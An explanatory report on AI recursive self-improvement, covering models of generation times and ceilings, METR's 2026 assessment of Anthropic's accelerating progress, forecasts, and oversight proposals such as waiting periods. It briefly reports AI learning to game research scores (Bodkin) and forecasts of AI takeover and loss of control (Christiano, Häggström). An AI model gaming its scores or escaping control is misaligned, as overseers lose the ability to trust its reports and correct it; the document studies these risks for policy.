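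*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when AI organisations share their improvements, the industry as a whole can accelerate itself even if no single organisation could do so alone. A measurement from one laboratory could therefore underestimate how much AI improvements speed up further improvement across the industry.

The wider loop takes longer to complete because it includes building factories and power plants. The equations above leave out such delays, so in them every improvement helps with the next one immediately.

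### The time it takes to go round the loop

In reality, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second long, and listeners may not notice the separate steps. In AI research, each step can last months or years.

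If every round takes the same time, A stays finite, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by any date and each adds a finite amount. For example, dA/dt = A² gives a singularity when A changes continuously. If A instead increases by A² once per round, it grows much faster than exponentially but stays finite.

Ord's theorem states exactly when a singularity can happen. If round n takes a time T_n and adds ΔA_n to ability, there is a singularity if and only if

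- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... has a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit.

Large gains per round cannot produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the series Yampolskiy used, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total time is finite and a singularity follows even if round n adds only 1/n to ability.

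Whether the process reaches a singularity matters less in practice than it sounds. The first case has no singularity, but if ability doubled every round, it would double 82 times in the first five years, a gain of more than 24 orders of magnitude. In the second case, the singularity comes after about 101 years. An AI developer or a government would find the first case far more alarming.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better way to pretrain models takes months. An AI can improve its scaffolding, the software that connects it to tools and manages its work, in seconds. But quick loops like this one cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so their gains would probably run out soon if the underlying model stayed the same.

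With a floor on the generation time, Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through these phases:

- At first people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
- The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
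- Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies ability by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount, ability would rise in a straight line. If the factor increased with each round, growth would keep accelerating despite the floor.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the pace once there is plenty of research effort. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled, so AI developers had to use some of their software improvements to shorten training runs. This hardly changed the probability of fitting three years of progress into one. However, training runs in this version of the model can keep getting shorter, so it doesn't cover what happens when they reach a minimum length.

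### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years when, in 1985, Ray Solomonoff asked what would happen if AI systems did the research behind this growth. Each doubling of computing speed would also double the speed of the researchers, so the first doubling would take two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., is four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite. Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity, though he expects the laws of physics to prevent one in the strict sense.

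Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. Computer speed doubles at 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years, so after four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold gain each year.

| Shortest possible doubling | Gain after 4 years | Gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| Three months | 32-fold | 512-fold |
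| One month | 64-fold | About 260,000-fold |
| No minimum | Infinite | – |

For the first three and three-quarter years, progress would look the same with a three-month floor on the doubling time as with no floor. The height of the floor has little effect on the gain by the fourth year but an enormous effect a year later. Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the time needed to build chip factories, both of which would delay the doublings.

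### When the ceiling affects the timing

A ceiling, whichever of those on Ord's list comes first, limits growth in a different way. The equation for the logistic curve is

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate far below it. If A starts at 1, the time it takes to reach a higher level A is

t = (1/g) ln[A(K − 1)/(K − A)].

When K is much larger than A, the fraction in brackets is almost exactly A, so K has almost no effect on the result. The table shows how long a hundredfold gain takes if growth starts at about tenfold a year, and how long it takes if the growth rate g is doubled, to about tenfold every six months.

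| Ceiling | Hundredfold gain at the starting rate | At twice the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 200 | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^6 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 10^12 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |

Raising the ceiling from a million to a trillion changes the time by less than an hour, while doubling the growth rate always halves it. The ceiling matters only when it is close to or below the target level. For the target here, a ceiling of 200 matters, and one of 110 matters more. A ten-millionfold gain takes seven years with a ceiling of a trillion but never happens with a ceiling of a million.

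These results depend on the logistic curve slowing down late. In Davidson and Houlden's model, returns begin to fall with the first doubling, so a higher ceiling lets progress accelerate for longer, and its height affects the pace much earlier. Their ceiling also limits how much progress can happen in a single year. Thirty years of progress would need about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, nearly twice the top of their range, so they don't expect it in one year without a major change in how AI works. The pace largely determines when AI makes a hundredfold gain, but decades of progress within a year would also require a high ceiling.

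### The unit of intelligence and the unknown parameters

Ability has no agreed unit, so many of these models use A for efficiency, which researchers can measure by the computing power a task takes. Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. AI could also choose to work on becoming more intelligent, so he suggests treating the efficiency models as something of a lower limit on what might happen.

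The choice of scale can turn exponential growth into a straight line, as with chess ratings. A singularity is less sensitive to this choice, because when A goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose A is the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. If the AI becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task, A becomes infinite, while the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord thinks this could happen to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean that the AI never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests. The AI could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

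Better measurements of the returns would help, but they can't easily settle whether growth will run away. In two hypothetical cases, the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last in one case, as at the start of Davidson and Houlden's median case, and 3.5% more in the other.

| Gain | If doublings get shorter | If doublings get longer |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 4.7 months | 5.4 months |
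| About a millionfold | 15 months | 28 months |
| About a trillionfold | 22 months | 85 months |
| Infinite | 29 months | Never |

The returns are above one in the first case and below one in the second, yet after five doublings the two are only three weeks apart. Estimates of AI progress are far too rough to detect such a difference. Even a precise measurement would apply only to the period it covered, since returns can rise or fall later. Ord therefore recommends also tracking how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

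AI's ability could grow faster than exponentially without approaching a singularity. If it grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would remain finite at every date, even though the basic equation would seem to imply a singularity from the first three months' growth. Change could also be rapid without runaway growth, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

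## Measurements and forecasts of the current pace

The most detailed measurement so far of whether AI progress has sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. Many forecasters then revised their dates for AI that could take over AI research, and some now expect it in 2027.

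### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of their performance.

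Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a result someone can grade) about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes models that Anthropic never released, which METR dated by the day when most employees gained access to them.

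Readers can't check most of the case for this conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic's reason was that such information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

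Two other details affect how much to trust the result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public risk report from August, which, as Brinsa recounts, put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but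 considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

### A steeper trend or a single jump

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

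The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to trust the higher figure. A slow stretch at Anthropic before October 2025 would also inflate the higher figure, because it compares the company with its own past.

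Over a single year, a one-time jump can look much like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 14 points at once. The index rises 29 points that year, almost double the usual amount, but only 15 the year after. Something like this could have happened at Anthropic, which introduced a new top model family, Mythos, during the period.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well.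 If so, progress has accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because once a model answers nearly every question on a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching this point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure too.

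Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined from 2023 onward. It linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new way of building AI can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured, so a steeper trend does not by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

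### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

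AI was still mainly helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen early signs that it might soon.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's previous risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. Even an accurate answer can mislead, because if AI makes a task 20 times faster, people may do many such tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Researchers who set up an experiment in an hour instead of two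 days also still have to wait for its training run.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead used the growth in Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026 to estimate that AI had plausibly more than doubled what the company's researchers achieved. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The method overestimates the gain if AI writes wordier code than people do, or code that adds little to the research.

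### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speed-up at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The argument starts from effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra progress. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from software. For overall progress to be twice as fast, software must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before. That is 3 times as fast if s is a half, and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

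Researchers also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and chips matter about equally, as in Davidson and Houlden's formula with α = 1/2. Research input then rises with the square root of labour, so making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore settles on about 10 times as much labour, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

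A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that each researcher does ten days of work per calendar day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work. If the exponent λ is 0.6, matching a tenfold speed-up would take about 46 times as many people. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have let Anthropic match it.

The figure of ten depends heavily on numbers that METR either gave with a wide range or did not publish. The table below shows how much AI would have to speed up researchers if labour makes up two-thirds, a half or a third of research input and chips make up the rest. It assumes that software supplies half of normal progress and that AI causes 80% of the acceleration.

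| Overall acceleration | Software acceleration due to AI | Labour counts for two-thirds | Labour counts for half | Labour counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 18 | 74 |

The results range from less than 2 to more than 70, even though METR considers every overall acceleration in the table possible. They also leave out the fact that new ideas get harder to find, which may matter more than Cotra's step from nine to ten suggests. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software normally doubles every three months, and each doubling makes further progress 16% slower for the same effort. Six months at two and a half times the usual pace would bring five doublings instead of two. The three extra doublings would nearly triple the labour needed to maintain that pace.

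Cotra notes that the estimate of ten is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls, but the polls are too unreliable to add much support. The estimate is less certain than the general finding that AI speeds up researchers more than it speeds up progress. This holds in every row of the table, because training compute and chips for experiments haven't accelerated along with the researchers.

### Whether the speed-up will feed itself

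Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Researchers who work ten times faster would build AI that makes them faster still. Whether this continues depends on the returns to research, and a single doubling of the pace is weak evidence about those returns.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He breaks the feedback loop into three links:

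- Better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because AI added a lot of labour while capabilities rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
- More labour raises the total research effort, even without more chips. METR's result counts against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. However, a shortage of chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and Anthropic would not have run into that cap yet.
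- More research effort produces better AI. This link looks a bit stronger than before, because some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected.

Davidson concludes that it could still go either way. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR was able to look.

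Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. One of his reasons was that he saw no signs of acceleration, but he wrote this in September, before METR's assessment. METR's estimate weakens that reason but is compatible with his main argument, because AI could double the pace of progress once and then need to keep improving just to maintain that pace.

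Naam and Cotra agree that progress gets harder and takes ever more resources. Naam concludes that better AI may only keep the pace from falling, while Cotra concludes that AI must already be contributing a great deal, because the pace has risen anyway. It is also uncertain how far AI falls short of a self-sustaining loop of improvement. One rough analysis estimates that each point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research 9% more productive and that a self-sustaining loop needs 15%, so the loop is too weak by less than a factor of two. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

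Other sceptics accept that AI speeds up research tasks but doubt that progress will speed up as much. In *Lossy self-improvement*, written in March, Lambert (2026) expected at least a year of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. Responding to an Anthropic chart of how far AI had automated the company's research tasks, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, compares this automation with that of software engineering, where many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point and release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off.

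Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks, and that work would limit the pace. METR's estimate can't settle whether this is right, because it covers well-specified tasks, on which Narayanan also expects AI to do well.

Narayanan and his colleagues have also studied AI agents doing open-ended research and found weaknesses in creativity, judgement and other areas. Narayanan leaves these weaknesses out of his argument because AI developers might overcome them soon. He puts more weight on what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers become more productive while science as a whole slows down. AI could make this worse, since researchers who rely on the same few models may develop similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether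 this will hurt the companies turning to AI-led research.

### Forecasts after the assessment

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By August 2026, the group's members had moved to later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could keep the best people in the world.

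In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that point to come in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. They calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about what METR's two main figures give (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. It also puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

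Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of projecting the new data forward:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much each point on Epoch's index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
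| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff members' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from the same company and some rely on the same staff polls. The earliest date comes from the small minority of the model's runs that match what happened. The model gave that outcome less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong, and the matching runs may be wrong about the future too. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no strong conclusion. Requiring the runs to also show an AI contribution of only 1.2-fold in May gives later dates.

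The surprise also depends on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the overall acceleration would be 1.3-fold, and if 80% of that were due to AI, AI's contribution would be 1.24-fold. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, a range that includes this figure.

Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modified the AI Futures model to see what happens if AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check. In his model, AI needs two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large training run. An AI can get better at this with practice, since it can run the experiment to find out. The other is knowing whether a good score means the model is better for its users. Feedback on this is slow and hard to measure, and an AI can learn to game the scores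 instead.

In the AI Futures model, research judgement improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. A gain of that size would make an average researcher better than all but about one in 700. Bodkin keeps this rate for predicting large runs but lowers it to half a standard deviation for judging real value. With these rates, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate.

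Slowing one skill's improvement by a factor of six thus delays the result by only 20 months, because the rest of AI research keeps accelerating. The rate of half a standard deviation is an assumption that nobody has measured. If such judgement were hardly improving, the delay could be much longer.

Other forecasters forecast different events and dates, so their numbers are hard to compare. Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year is among the most alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that when growth is exponential,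 small changes in how fast it accelerates can move the date a lot.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. He does not take every benchmark at face value, having argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

All these forecasts assume much faster change than Naam does, but they are less certain than their dates suggest. Most were revised within two weeks of a single assessment of one company, and another assessment could move them again, either earlier or later.

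### What the pace says about the ceiling

None of these measurements or forecasts shows how far AI is from a ceiling. AECI scores models relative to one another, and the forecasters define their milestones by comparison with people. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 whether software can improve by another 9 or 17 orders of magnitude.

The measured pace is weak evidence that the nearest ceiling isn't very close. On a logistic curve, growth falls to half its unhindered rate when AI is halfway to the ceiling. If Anthropic's models were that close to a limit on well-specified tasks, their progress should have slowed, but METR found that it had sped up. However, a large increase in research effort could hide such a slowdown for a while, and progress on other tasks might differ.

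Benchmarks can also make it look as if models have reached a ceiling when they haven't, because scores level off near 100% once a test has no harder questions. A real ceiling could also look like a temporary weakness. Narayanan and his colleagues found that AI agents had limited judgement. This might be because training data lack something people find hard to put into words, which is one of the lower ceilings on Ord's list, or it might be a weakness that the next few models overcome. Giving those models the same research tasks would help distinguish between the two explanations.

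## When oversight has to be in place

It takes time to evaluate an AI model, get an outside opinion on it or pass a law about it, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. How early oversight has to start depends on how long it takes to set up and how much AI changes in that time.

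### How much AI improves during a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, indicates how long reviews take. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with information that can be up to 30 days old at publication. When a report needs external review, Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis.

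The table shows how many times more efficient AI software becomes over various periods, starting from the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

| Period | At sixfold a year | At twice that pace | At ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.07 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 90 days | 1.6 | 2.4 | about 80 |
| Six months | 2.4 | 6 | about 7,800 |
| Two years | 36 | about 1,300 | about 4 × 10^15 |

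At ten times the pace, a 30-day review takes as long, measured in progress, as a ten-month review does at the ordinary pace.

Delays of this kind have already happened. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15, the date it assessed. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration by then, although *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned the other way. At twice the sixfold pace, software becomes three times as efficient in sixteen weeks, so even a firm answer would have come late.

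New laws take longer. If a legislature starts work in December 2026 and needs two years, the law would take effect in December 2028. Bodkin gives two dates for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. The first, June 2027, is eighteen months before the law would take effect, and the second, February 2029, is two months after.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence around early 2028 and argues that most people in AI safety policy are working on plans that will produce results too late. Jurkovic recommends pressing the laboratories directly, or seeking a California law or executive order, to get a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Lobbying Congress or the White House would become a priority only after a very serious incident.

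Governments can act faster when they already have the powers they need. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. But restricting customers' access to a model does not by itself stop its developer from using it for research, which is where recursive self-improvement happens.

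### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can meet in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
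- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April, after readers found the wording unclear.

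On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock market listing documents that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. This doesn't contradict the announcement, which was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model. Cotra went further and read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

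Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic pledged to stop unless it could be certain that its AI would be safe, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". At this stage, Anthropic now plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to check the records for problems, do ambitious security research, and have outsiders review its risk reports. It promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In that case, the delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

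### Whether speed gives an earlier warning

A threshold based on the speed of progress should usually give an earlier warning than one based on AI replacing researchers. Unless automation happens all at once, progress will double its pace before reaching the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation. The forecasts fit this order, since Anthropic announced the acceleration in November 2026, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace human researchers in 2027.

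But a change of speed takes time to observe. Suppose models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and each score could be wrong by five points. If the pace doubles, the extra progress takes four months to exceed that error. If software efficiency was growing sixfold a year and now grows 36-fold, it more than triples in those four months. A test of what a model can do is quicker, because evaluators can run it as soon as the model is ready. Regulators could therefore combine the speed threshold with tests for abilities that fall short of replacing every researcher. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

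Anthropic acknowledged the delay in its filings. In October it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. Letting the threshold depend on expected progress avoids some of the delay, but outsiders can't check the result. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, and it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

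Ord's proposal that laboratories report their generation times could provide an early warning that is easier to check. If each generation triples effective compute, shortening the time between generations from six months to three raises annual growth from ninefold to 81-fold. This is the doubling in the pace of progress in Anthropic's example. A regulator who received the dates could notice the change as soon as the first three-month generation was finished, without trusting a benchmark. Companies would also disclose less about their methods by reporting dates than by sharing the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted.

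Shorter generations don't always mean faster progress, because each generation may bring a smaller gain. The regulator would also have to define a generation, since companies update their models in many small steps and change the software around them even more often. Reported dates would therefore be most useful as a reason to investigate.

### Proposals to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists chief executives and chief scientists among the first signatories. The employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this. Mowshowitz stresses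 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not for a slowdown at that point.

On November 30, Amodei proposed a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

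Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first and that developers can make it safe. But he thinks developers need to slow down at this stage.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it has also delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

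The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risks very small would probably take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would require an international agreement. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China. Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step but wants a longer one. The group also prefers limiting the computing power used for AI research to Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach a certain capability without matching safety improvements.

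### What a waiting period buys

A wait between generations sets a minimum generation time, so it slows growth most when generations are short. Suppose again that each generation triples effective compute, and that all progress stops during a 90-day wait. If a generation normally takes six months, the wait extends it to nine and reduces yearly growth from ninefold to about fourfold. If a generation normally takes one month, the wait extends it to four and reduces yearly growth from about 530,000-fold to 27-fold.

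Under Amodei's plan, however, progress wouldn't stop, because researchers could go on using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give this as the reason why they find such a modest effect. Both their estimates of the delay and Lifland's come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
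|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new model. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. They are also medians of very wide ranges, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right because they rely on the same forecasting model.

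Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even if we were six generations away from losing control, and nothing improved during the waits, waiting 14 days each time would add only 84 days. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour is no substitute for stopping.

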